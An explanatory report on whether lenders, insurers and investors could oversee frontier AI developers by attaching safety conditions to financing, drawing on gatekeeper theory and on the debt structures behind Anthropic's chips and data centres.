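# Banks, insurers and bond markets as a means of overseeing frontier AI

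## What would it mean for financiers to oversee frontier AI?

Lenders, insurers and investors could oversee frontier AI by making safety a condition of the money and insurance that large AI projects depend on. Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running these models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings, power lines and cooling. A computing project, meaning a data centre or the AI chips inside it, can cost tens of billions of dollars, which few companies can pay from income. Even the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, borrow part of the money. A developer that still spends more than it earns has to raise nearly all of it from lenders and investors.

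Borrowing creates a need for insurance. A lender whose repayment depends on a data centre and its chips will usually want them insured against fire, storm and breakdown before it releases the money. Landlords and large customers often want the developer to carry liability cover as well.

A safety condition is a requirement, attached to financing or insurance, about how an AI developer behaves or how its computers are used. Suppose a bank agrees to lend $10 billion for a data centre that a developer will rent for fifteen years, and pays out the loan in instalments during construction. The bank might release each instalment only after an independent auditor confirmed that the developer had tested its newest model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and had kept the safeguards it promised in public. Once the data centre was running, the developer might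 have to report any serious safety incident to the bank within a few days, and the bank could demand early repayment if the developer hid one. Banks already withhold instalments over missing permits or lapsed insurance, but a safety condition is unusual because a model can be dangerous even when the building is intact and the rent is paid on time.

### Gatekeepers

Lawyers have long tried to control conduct through somebody other than the person responsible for it. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gave this idea its usual name, "gatekeeper liability", which penalises private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation but did not. For example, a company needs audited accounts to sell shares to the public, so an auditor who refuses to sign can stop a fraud the police have not noticed. The gatekeeper must supply something "essential for the wrongdoing to succeed"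 (Kraakman, quoted in Hu, 2021, *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*).

Kraakman did not think that every supplier should have to police its customers. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four criteria:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
- Private gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
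- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whichever other suppliers the wrongdoer might try.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the burden that checks place on innocent customers. Hu lists a wrongdoer's limited assets among the reasons direct penalties fail. This reason applies with some force to frontier AI, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the value of everything a developer owns, and raising a fine or damages award above that value adds no deterrence.

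Kraakman distinguished several roles for a gatekeeper. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. A bouncer turns away customers who look bad on some simple measure. A chaperone has a long relationship with the client and can watch and influence more complex behaviour. An insurer that declines a policy acts as a bouncer, while the bank in the example above would be a chaperone. The chaperone role probably suits AI better, because a model's safety is hard to judge by a simple measure and changes with each new version.

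The theory has two difficulties. Kraakman wrote about misconduct, but training a powerful AI model is generally lawful, so somebody must first decide what the financier is guarding against. The second difficulty is evasion. Regulators once relied on internet companies to remove unlawful material because it passed through their systems, but peer-to-peer file sharing then removed the middleman. The US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but Zittrain observes that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software.

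### Control through a network hub

Evasion is harder where everyone depends on the same few intermediaries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a political science paper on how states coerce one another, describes the world economy as a set of networks, made of nodes (such as banks or internet exchanges) and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most connections, where they can reach the most partners, so a few hubs eventually carry most of the traffic.

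Farrell and Newman's main financial example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. It sent its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Its founders wanted something faster and safer than telex and did not plan to build an instrument of foreign policy. But a state with power over SWIFT can learn who is paying whom, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can have a bank or a country shut out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

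Besides a network of the right shape, either effect requires a state with physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. The United States has both in financial messaging, provided its European allies agree. It also has jurisdiction over internet communications and can oblige companies to hand over information, but it lacks the institutions to order another country cut off.

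Farrell and Newman do not, however, expect these dynamics in markets for commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. This matters for AI finance because a loan is more like a commodity than a SWIFT message is. Thousands of institutions lend dollars, and a borrower refused by one can ask another.

### The five tests

Taken together, the two theories give five tests that a financier must pass before it can act as a check on a developer.

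- Need: the project cannot go ahead without the service. This is Kraakman's "essential" support.
- Concentration: few providers supply it. Otherwise the developer uses the market alternatives that Kraakman worried about, and no hub exists.
- Sight: the provider can see the relevant conduct at a reasonable cost.
- Motive: the provider loses something by ignoring the conduct. Where looking away pays better, the law has to change the sums.
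- Authority: the law lets the provider act, and any state that wants to direct the provider has jurisdiction over it and an institution able to use that jurisdiction.

A service is a chokepoint if it passes the tests of need and concentration. Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. Even the only insurer in the world willing to cover a data centre would be no check on the AI inside it if the insurer did not know what the AI was doing.

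Card payments for counterfeit goods show all five at work. Around 2010, sellers of fake software, medicines and luxury goods paid spammers a commission to bring in customers. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 of these selling operations and their banks for two years, partly by placing orders. The sellers needed the card networks, which carried more than 95% of revenue at one large online pharmacy. Banking was also concentrated, with just three banks handling payments for the sites behind more than 95% of the spam e-mails in the team's earlier study. A seller could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a lost banking relationship could take weeks and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in retained revenue.

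Banks were less able to detect illicit sales. Some sellers hid behind shell companies, so a bank might see nothing odd in its own records. Brand owners solved this by buying fakes undercover and passing the evidence to the card networks, which could identify the bank that had taken the money. The banks' motive to act was weaker still at first, because processors could charge risky merchants 10% or more of each sale, against less than 2% for an ordinary shop. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules and raised its fines, and a bank that persisted could ultimately lose the right to open merchant accounts. The networks' authority came from their contracts with the banks, which by then explicitly banned transactions for counterfeit goods and unlawful prescription drugs. The White House's coordinator for intellectual property had also helped to negotiate the complaints procedure.

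McCoy and colleagues found that a focused campaign decimated card-financed sales of counterfeit software. In medicines, where brand owners ran the campaign less carefully, some operations closed, but others turned to riskier payment methods and learned to evade the undercover buyers. The method can work, but its effects fade if the campaign isn't kept up. It would also be harder to apply to AI, because one cheap purchase settled whether a seller was dealing in fakes, while judging whether a frontier model is safe takes specialists with privileged access, and they may disagree.

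### What the law already requires

Governments already exercise some oversight of frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models at release, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also puts an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European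 Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. In Washington, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

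Most of these rules apply to models that exist or are close to release, and much of what they require is publishing and reporting. None of them requires a developer to satisfy anyone about safety before building the data centre for its next model. A lender makes its decision at that point and can withhold the whole loan. By comparison, California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, one ten-thousandth of the cost of a $10 billion project. The statutes would still help a lender, because an auditor can check a developer's conduct against its published safety framework.

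### Proposals and objections

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the broadest case for using markets to oversee AI. It argues that four mechanisms turn AI risk into financial risk: insurance, auditing, procurement standards (the terms that large buyers set for suppliers) and investors' due diligence before committing money. It also argues that all four depend on information, so it calls for developers to disclose facts about their systems in a standard form.

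Tomei and colleagues write an investment's risk-adjusted value as RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. A project with an expected profit of $10 billion and a σ of $4 billion is worth $8 billion to an investor whose λ is 0.5, but only $2 billion to one whose λ is 2. Poor information shifts λ, which they model as λ(I) = λ₀e^(sI), where I is the gap between what the developer knows and what the investor knows. A wider gap makes investors more timid if s is positive and more reckless if s is negative. They think λ is low in periods of AI hype, though the equation only illustrates a mechanism and they do not estimate s from data. If they are right about hype, investors apply the least discipline in the years when the most money is going into computing projects.

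Tomei and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the formula. E(X) counts only the investor's own returns, so it leaves out harm to other people unless a court, a regulator or a contract makes the investor pay for it. Their case studies are consistent with this. Owners of commercial property replaced their roofs when insurers raised premiums, but the buildings at risk were their own. BP's investors pressed for fuller disclosure and better safety after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, by which time the company had lost 55% of its market value. This is evidence that investors react to a disaster that has cost them money, but rather weak evidence that they prevent one. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

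Others want a more formal role for private bodies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to supply oversight, and Dean Ball has proposed a framework for private governance of frontier AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) dismisses such schemes as unnecessary because insurance is already a mature, regulated industry, though it concedes that a suitable insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments make cover compulsory. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives investors a smaller role, treating large asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds as one of several partly independent centres of control, each able to question developers without waiting for the others.

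Some doubts about oversight by financiers are practical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says it is uncertain how much demand for safety audits insurance and investor due diligence will create, and presents direct legal mandates as a hedge in case market forces are too weak. Lenders also have a conflict of interest, because they make money from the borrowers they are supposed to monitor.

The objection in principle is that private firms should not make rules of this kind. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article about companies that regulators turn into enforcers against other companies, finds the approach promising for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme will create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Payment companies have given some grounds for this worry. In 2003, PayPal announced that it would stop processing payments for adult content, including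 legal content. A developer can challenge a public regulator's decision in court, and voters can remove the government behind it. But a bank that declines a loan usually owes nobody an explanation, and members of the public who think its safety conditions are too lax have no standing to complain. The objection is weaker where a legislature has written the standard and the bank only checks compliance, and strongest where the bank sets the standard itself.

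## Who pays for frontier computing projects?

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt, roughly what 850,000 American homes use, costs about $41 billion. A campus a fifth of that size costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the building and $0.4 billion on its power supply.

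The money often passes through several organizations before it reaches the chip supplier. A life insurer might put its customers' premiums into an investment fund, which lends to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction. The SPV buys the chips, rents them to a frontier AI developer, and uses the rent to repay the fund. A hyperscaler with enough income can buy the chips itself.

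Five sources supply most of the money: hyperscalers' own cash, their corporate bonds, bank loans, private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers rather than banks), and debt issued by special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) and repaid from rent. SPV debt overlaps with bank loans and private credit because those lenders provide some of it, so adding up the published figures would count some money twice.

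### Cash and corporate bonds

Hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of income. Combined capital spending by five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. *The economics of the AI boom*, an analysis on a personal website, estimates that the share of AI capital spending paid from internal cash has fallen from about 100% to about 60% in three years. At 60%, internal cash would cover some $480 billion of the projected $800 billion, so it is probably still the largest source.

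Bonds fill much of the gap. A corporate bond is a loan divided into tradable pieces, which a company sells to many investors. Chicago Booth (2026) puts the hyperscalers' bond sales at about $120 billion in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Their sales in the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025. Buyers of these bonds lend to the whole company, so they have no claim on any particular data centre, and the company can usually spend the money as it likes.

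The US Federal Reserve uses a broader measure. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes in detail the new section on data centres in the Fed's Financial Stability Report of November 2026. The Fed found that new debt tied to "advanced computing" had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the $130 billion for all of 2023. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued this year, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed put outstanding public debt at more than $1.1 trillion and said that private deals make the total harder to measure.

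The $680 billion is much larger than the hyperscalers' bond sales partly because the Fed also counts other borrowers and other kinds of debt, such as project finance. But technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of it, according to *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026), a Chinese news account of the Fed's findings.

### Banks and private credit

The Fed's figure of close to $1 trillion measures the exposure of the largest US bank holding companies to a group of businesses, not only their loans for data centres. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) lists these businesses as large technology firms, data-centre developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and the utilities involved in financing advanced computing. The figure therefore includes credit to power companies as well as construction loans. If a bank lends to a private credit fund that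 lends the money on to a data centre, the same dollar appears in the figures for both the bank and the fund.

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found in *Financing the AI boom* that outstanding private credit loans to AI companies totalled more than $200 billion in January 2026, almost 8% of all private credit, up from less than 1%. They count every company that the data provider PitchBook classes under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, which presumably includes many software firms that own no data centre. The average loan was $169 million. The chip financing for Anthropic described below is about 200 times that size and equal to roughly a sixth of the January total, which suggests that the total is already out of date.

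Aldasoro and colleagues also found that AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate on these loans, while borrowers in other sectors paid 6.1. Private lenders evidently saw AI companies as ordinary credit risks, and the margin shows no sign that they charged extra for dangers specific to AI.

Private lenders do examine the tenant. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone, three of the large fund managers in this market, all stress the length of their data-centre leases. A long lease with a reliable tenant lets a lender predict its income years ahead without considering what the tenant does with the computers.

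### Debt backed by leases

Long leases also make it possible to finance a data centre without the hyperscaler borrowing at all. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks, describes the usual structure. Sponsors put equity into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions, while banks provide it with funding lines. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and sometimes adds a guarantee. The SPV uses the rent to repay its lenders.

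The BIS calls the result "shadow borrowing", because the hyperscaler owes years of fixed payments that work much like debt but mostly stay off its balance sheet. US accounting rules do not require a company to book a lease until the asset goes into use. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the best-known example. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a joint venture raised the $27 billion for it. Blue Owl owned 80% of the venture, so the debt stayed off Meta's books.

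Hyperscalers have several reasons to rent. Slides from Columbia Business School list a shortage of operating cash, the speed of leasing existing space, and uncertainty about how much computing they will need. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb adds, in *Financing the Data Center Boom*, that off-balance-sheet deals protect the financial ratios on which the companies' credit ratings depend.

No official total exists for SPV debt. *The economics of the AI boom* estimates the 2026 build at $646 billion, or about $786 billion with off-balance-sheet projects included, which implies about $140 billion of such financing that year. This is only a rough guide, since the paper's starting figure is well below Van Nieuwerburgh's $800 billion.

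The Fed measured the promises that make this borrowing possible. Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. These other commitments included take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods, and residual value guarantees, which promise that an asset will still be worth a stated amount when a lease ends. By comparison, the debt on the companies' own balance sheets is around $800 billion. EconoTimes reports that it had passed that level by mid-2026, whereas Michael Barr, a Fed governor whom Lichtenberg quotes, expected it to do so by the end of the year.

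These commitments are not another pool of money. They are promises to pay, many of them years away, and other companies borrow against them. The Fed added them up at face value and warned that they are "not directly comparable" with debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and reached $3.18 trillion:

- contracts for supplies such as chips and energy: $1.93 trillion
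- leases that had not begun: $1.14 trillion
- guarantees for other companies, counted at the most they could cost: $115 billion

The European Central Bank counted more than $4 trillion in commitments at eight companies, the Fed's seven plus Anthropic. It also used a different method, so the gap between the two totals does not show that commitments grew.

### Anthropic's chips

A developer without a rich parent company, such as Anthropic, can rely on debt to pay for computers. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

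The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt with interest, and the racks are the collateral.

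The debt has three tranches. The $6 billion A1 tranche pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, the $24 billion A2 tranche pays 5.75%, and the $4.5 billion B tranche pays 8.5%. If the SPV runs short of money, it must repay A1 and A2 before B. Broadcom has also promised to cover part of any losses on A1 and A2, but none on B.

If Anthropic stopped paying when the SPV owed the full $34.5 billion, Broadcom could take over the lease and pay the rent itself, or arrange a sale of the racks. If the racks sold for $15 billion, all of it would go to the A1 and A2 investors, who are owed $30 billion. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion, well within its reported maximum of $29 billion, and the B investors would get nothing. The chips would still work for whoever took over the lease or bought them, so a default moves computing power to another user.

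The lenders release the money in stages. Epoch AI expects about 16 releases over a little more than a year, averaging about $2.2 billion each, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. The SPV draws the money as racks arrive, which keeps the debt in line with the collateral. A lender could in principle attach other conditions to each release.

### Anthropic's data centres

A separate set of lenders paid for the buildings that house the chips. Anthropic rents data-centre space from Fluidstack, a cloud company, which leases it from project companies at five sites. The project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction began.

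| Site | Sponsor | Computing load | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

The debt is about $10.6 million per megawatt of computing load. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates imply that the building and its power supply cost around $15.6 million per megawatt, so lenders seem to have lent roughly two-thirds of that. This is close to the figure of about 70% for data-centre debt in notes on a talk at Princeton.

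Google backs the rent at all five sites, on terms that differ by site. At Lake Mariner, it can pay any rent Fluidstack misses and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. Its backing takes effect only when each lease begins, so during construction the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. The lenders charge 7.75% interest, which suggests they still see a real risk of delay or loss.

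### Who could have refused

Few of the lenders could have stopped Anthropic by refusing alone. Without Apollo, the chip deal would have lost its organiser and probably been delayed by some months, but Blackstone was already involved and could perhaps have led it. If a single bank had refused, other investors could have taken up its share. If every B investor had refused, Anthropic would have been $4.5 billion short, or 13% of the total, and would have had to find the cash or persuade Broadcom to guarantee more. A joint refusal by all the lenders would have been much harder to overcome, because the chips cost almost four times Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2025.

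If Broadcom had refused to backstop the debt, borrowing would have been more expensive. Had the A2 investors demanded the B tranche's 8.5%, Anthropic's interest bill would have risen by $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the difference between the two rates as an upper bound on the value of the backstop, since A2 investors are also repaid first. But investors lent only $4.5 billion at 8.5%. Nobody knows whether they would have lent another $30 billion at a similar rate to a young company without a guarantor, so a refusal would more likely have led to a smaller or slower purchase.

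Google had the most power to refuse, because the plan depended on it for both chips and rent support. If it had refused to supply TPUs, there would have been no chip deal, and Anthropic would have had to negotiate with another supplier for a different kind of chip. If it had refused only to support the rent, the five project companies would have had to borrow on the promise of Fluidstack, a much weaker tenant. The effect on the interest rate is unknown, because Lake Mariner has no comparable debt without Google's support, but some sites might not have found lenders.

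Google's position also makes it an awkward safety check. Its parent, Alphabet, owns part of Anthropic and also owns Google DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. Discussing another Google backstop, for Anthropic's leases in Kentucky, Brinsa (2026) argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that such support can also secure rights to the computing capacity. A guarantor in Google's position might gain from a rival's failure, so it would be hard to tell whether it had refused support for safety or commercial reasons.

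Fluidstack is the tenant at all five sites, so if it had withdrawn, every lease would have had to be rewritten, though another cloud company could have taken its place. If one site's sponsor had refused, between 12% and 30% of the planned capacity would have been lost. The lenders to a single site had about the same power as its sponsor, unless the sponsor found other lenders. Sites with power and permits are scarce, so replacing one could take longer than replacing a lender.

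### Need

Whether a developer needs outside finance depends mainly on who owns it. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta develops its own models. The five hyperscalers spent an average of about $80 billion each in 2025, so a one-gigawatt campus at $41 billion would take about half of one company's average annual spending. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection implies that they cannot build everything they plan without borrowing. But if lenders refused to finance one campus because of the AI inside it, Alphabet could pay for that campus in cash and borrow for something else. A refusal to lend would therefore be effective only if it covered the whole company.

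Anthropic and OpenAI have no such parent. If Anthropic's rent repays all the chip debt over the five years, the principal alone is about $6.9 billion a year. That was more than three-quarters of its annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but only about 15% by May 2026, when annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Anthropic could now afford the same deal far more easily, but its plans have grown too. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip financing as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of computers for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028. At the first deal's price, that would cost somewhere under $700 billion.

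These developers can also rent computers that a hyperscaler has already paid for. The Princeton notes describe this as the normal arrangement, because landlords prefer tenants with strong credit. So an independent developer needs either lenders or a hyperscaler.

### Concentration

None of the lending markets is concentrated the way card payments or SWIFT are. A hyperscaler that spends its own cash needs no outside lender, and its bonds are held by many investors, who change over time. About a fifth of all private credit funds already lend to AI companies, though far fewer could arrange a $30 billion deal. The largest US banks look more like a hub because they lend to hyperscalers, SPVs and private credit funds, so pressure on them would affect several sources of funding at once. But they share the market with foreign banks and with insurers that lend directly.

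The riskier debt is spread even more widely. The Fed found that its holders include high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private vehicles. Barr warned that "it is hard to know where risk resides", and authorities would struggle to enlist lenders they cannot identify.

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The case is good evidence that lenders were plentiful in early 2026, but not that Anthropic could have managed without them. Lenders could also become scarcer. In a Fed survey of 23 market contacts in September and October, 87% named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. If many investors withdrew, those that remained could set stricter terms.

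There are far fewer guarantors than lenders. Alphabet accounts for $51.4 billion of the $115 billion of guarantees in Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction, followed by Broadcom with $29 billion and Meta with $28 billion. In August, after the period those figures cover, Nvidia added a guarantee of up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus where OpenAI will be the tenant. Including that guarantee, Nvidia and Alphabet provide almost three-quarters of the total. The count covers only seven companies and uses maximum amounts, so the true shares may differ. Still, for a developer without a rich parent company, a guarantee from a large supplier is closer to a chokepoint than any kind of loan. But Nvidia, Broadcom and Google give these guarantees to sell more chips, which makes the guarantees harder to use for oversight.

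## Could a lender make AI safety a condition of a loan?

A lender can attach almost any lawful condition to a loan, and banks that finance data centres already attach many. The checks that bankers and their lawyers described in 2026 cover power, permits, tenants, builders and neighbours. They don't cover what the AI models in the building can do or how carefully the developer tests them. A lender could add a safety condition without any new law if the borrower agreed to it. But the borrower is usually not the developer, and the standard penalty for a breach also hurts the lender.

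### What lenders investigate

Due diligence is the investigation a lender makes before it commits. Banks typically open talks at least a year before construction starts, according to a Reuters report in Idaho Business Review, *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026). They carry out technical, environmental, zoning, appraisal and insurance reviews. Karen Fang, who heads infrastructure finance at Bank of America, looks at a project's permits, local support and credit quality. For Asia, *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026) lists the deciding factors as electricity, readiness to build and the quality of tenants' commitments. Lenders also examine the credit of suppliers and contractors because many projects now include their own power plants and grid connections, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve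 as data center boom builds*.

Local opposition to data centres is lenders' newest concern. At least 75 projects worth about $130 billion faced it in the first quarter of 2026. By August, more than 200 moratoriums on data centres were active in 43 states, according to *Landlords, electricity, municipal pushback weigh on data center lending* (Donoghue, 2026). A couple of years ago, lenders mainly wanted to know whether the developer controlled the site and could get enough power. Local approvals have since become the top risk, according to lawyers interviewed for *Data Center Backlash Fogs Finance Picture For New Projects* (Goldberg, 2026). One of them called opposition "a project delivery risk, and therefore it's a credit risk". The law firm Cooley (2026), one of whose partners was also interviewed for that article, reports that lenders now make sponsors carry more of that risk.

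Banks took up the neighbours' complaints because a blocked project cannot repay its loan. AI safety could enter a credit review in the same way wherever unsafe conduct threatens the rent that repays the loan. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June, it interrupted a source of the income Anthropic uses to pay its landlords. A longer order might have worried the landlords' lenders. A credit officer would have no credit risk to record if a danger fell on strangers and did not affect the rent.

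Even when lenders do consider a risk, they may change only the terms of the loan. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers is not slowing the biggest bank lenders, though they are rethinking how they manage it. A banker at a foreign lender told Reuters that investors are growing comfortable with pricing the risk of cancellation because they expect demand for computing to stay high. If lenders treated AI safety the same way, a careless developer would pay slightly more interest and continue as before.

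Lenders look beyond the borrower on some matters specific to AI. *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing on chip finance by the law firm Clifford Chance, advises them to check export controls, limits on technology transfer and, for some projects, who controls the computers and who can access them. A project that fails these checks may lose customers or public funding. However, checking a borrower's customers is difficult. In 2025 JPMorgan and Citigroup lent $2.8 billion to a data-centre operator that did business with Megaspeed, a company now at the centre of a scandal surrounding Nvidia. The banks missed the risks, Campbell reports in *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. If two of the world's largest banks can overlook a problem with a borrower's customer, they would probably struggle to judge that customer's AI models without help.

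### What the loan agreement contains

The agreement gives the lender rights based on its findings. It begins with representations, which are statements of fact that the borrower makes at signing and often repeats each time it draws money. A data-centre borrower might state that it owns the land, holds valid permits and faces no serious lawsuit. If a statement proves false, the lender can act on that alone. In a safety representation, the developer could state that it has reported every serious incident it knows of.

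A condition precedent is something the borrower must show to be true before the lender pays out. Lenders use such conditions throughout construction. Kevin Curtin, who runs AI infrastructure banking at JPMorgan, told Reuters that builders must show before each drawdown that they still comply with the covenants and monitoring requirements. The data-centre operator CyrusOne has a $9.7 billion credit facility, part of which it can spend on new construction only once all permits and leases are in place.

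Covenants are promises about what the borrower will do while it owes the money. A financial covenant might require a project's income to stay at least 1.3 times its debt payments. According to Sidley's *The Lucrative AI Debt Market Disrupting Traditional Debt Lending*, lenders typically test these promises every quarter or half-year so they can step in before the borrower misses a payment. Project-finance loans usually contain such covenants. Property loans more often use a cash sweep, which sends a building's spare income to the lender. Data-centre loans now mix the two.

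Reporting duties give the lender the information it needs to enforce the covenants. For a building under construction, the reports mostly cover budgets and progress. Lenders to chip-leasing businesses are starting to ask for much more. Clifford Chance describes live monitoring of the computing service, with triggers that let the lender stop funding new purchases, end the arrangement or demand early repayment if service deteriorates. These reports cover whether the computers work and whether customers will pay, but include nothing about the models. Lenders who already act on live data from a computing service could also require a safety report.

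A serious breach becomes an event of default, which lets lenders demand early repayment or take the collateral. They can also waive the breach, with or without charging a higher rate in return, or withhold money not yet lent. Some contracts add step-in rights, which allow the lender to take over a failing party's role or bring in a replacement.

### Covenants on AI governance

Some lawyers already advise lenders to account for AI in their loans. Goulston & Storrs' *Lenders Beware* suggests changes at nearly every step of the lending process. The lender would ask how the company trains and maintains its models. The borrower would state that it has the right to use its training data and knows of no misuse of its models. It would also report material model failures, regulators' inquiries and AI lawsuits, and promise to maintain "reasonable AI governance frameworks", internal controls and policies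 for managing risk.

This is close to a safety condition, and the firm describes such covenants as an early warning of weak oversight. But its concern is the lender's losses from disruption, damage to the borrower's reputation, and loss of the intellectual property that serves as collateral. Earlier advice was narrower still. Bloomberg Law's *How AI Training Data Disputes May Shape Lending Risks* (2025) recommended covenants on borrowers' intellectual property, because lawsuits over training data could weaken AI companies' credit. A developer could satisfy such a covenant with properly licensed data and still release a model that helps people build weapons.

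The advice also assumes that the borrower itself develops, licenses or relies heavily on AI. It would suit a loan directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, or to a software company that builds on their models. It is a poor fit for an SPV that owns racks of chips and has no AI staff. Such a borrower could adopt a one-page AI policy and comply fully with the covenant without influencing any model. Goulston & Storrs does not expect AI clauses to become a uniform market standard soon.

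### Passing a duty down the chain

The lenders financing the buildings in the Anthropic deal are three contracts away from Anthropic, with a project company and Fluidstack in between. The law firm Quinn Emanuel writes, in a note on litigation risks in AI data centres, that such structures often "separate economic risk from operational control". The lenders could lose money if Anthropic behaved badly, but Anthropic has made them no promises about its conduct.

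Lawyers can carry a promise along the chain by repeating it in each contract. The project company would promise its lenders that it would put a safety clause in the lease, enforce it, and not waive it without their consent. Fluidstack, as tenant, would accept the clause and promise to include it in its own contract with Anthropic. Anthropic would promise to comply with the clause and let an evaluator check that it does. The evaluator could report directly to the lenders. A simpler method is a direct agreement, which is a contract between the lenders and a party further down the chain. Project financiers already use these agreements with builders and major customers.

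Leases already impose duties beyond rent. Under a triple-net lease, which hyperscalers often sign, the tenant also pays property tax, insurance and maintenance. Clifford Chance describes banks examining and amending customer contracts before they lend, while the parties are still negotiating, because otherwise the manufacturer cannot sell, the data centre cannot buy and the customer cannot lease. A safety clause would have to be added at that stage, since changing contracts after signing is much harder.

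However, lenders want leases that are difficult to end, because the rent repays the debt. If the clause let a landlord evict a developer over a failed safety test, the rent would be less certain and the loan more expensive. The rent would be at less risk if the clause instead let the landlord delay the next batch of computers while the developer kept paying for those it had.

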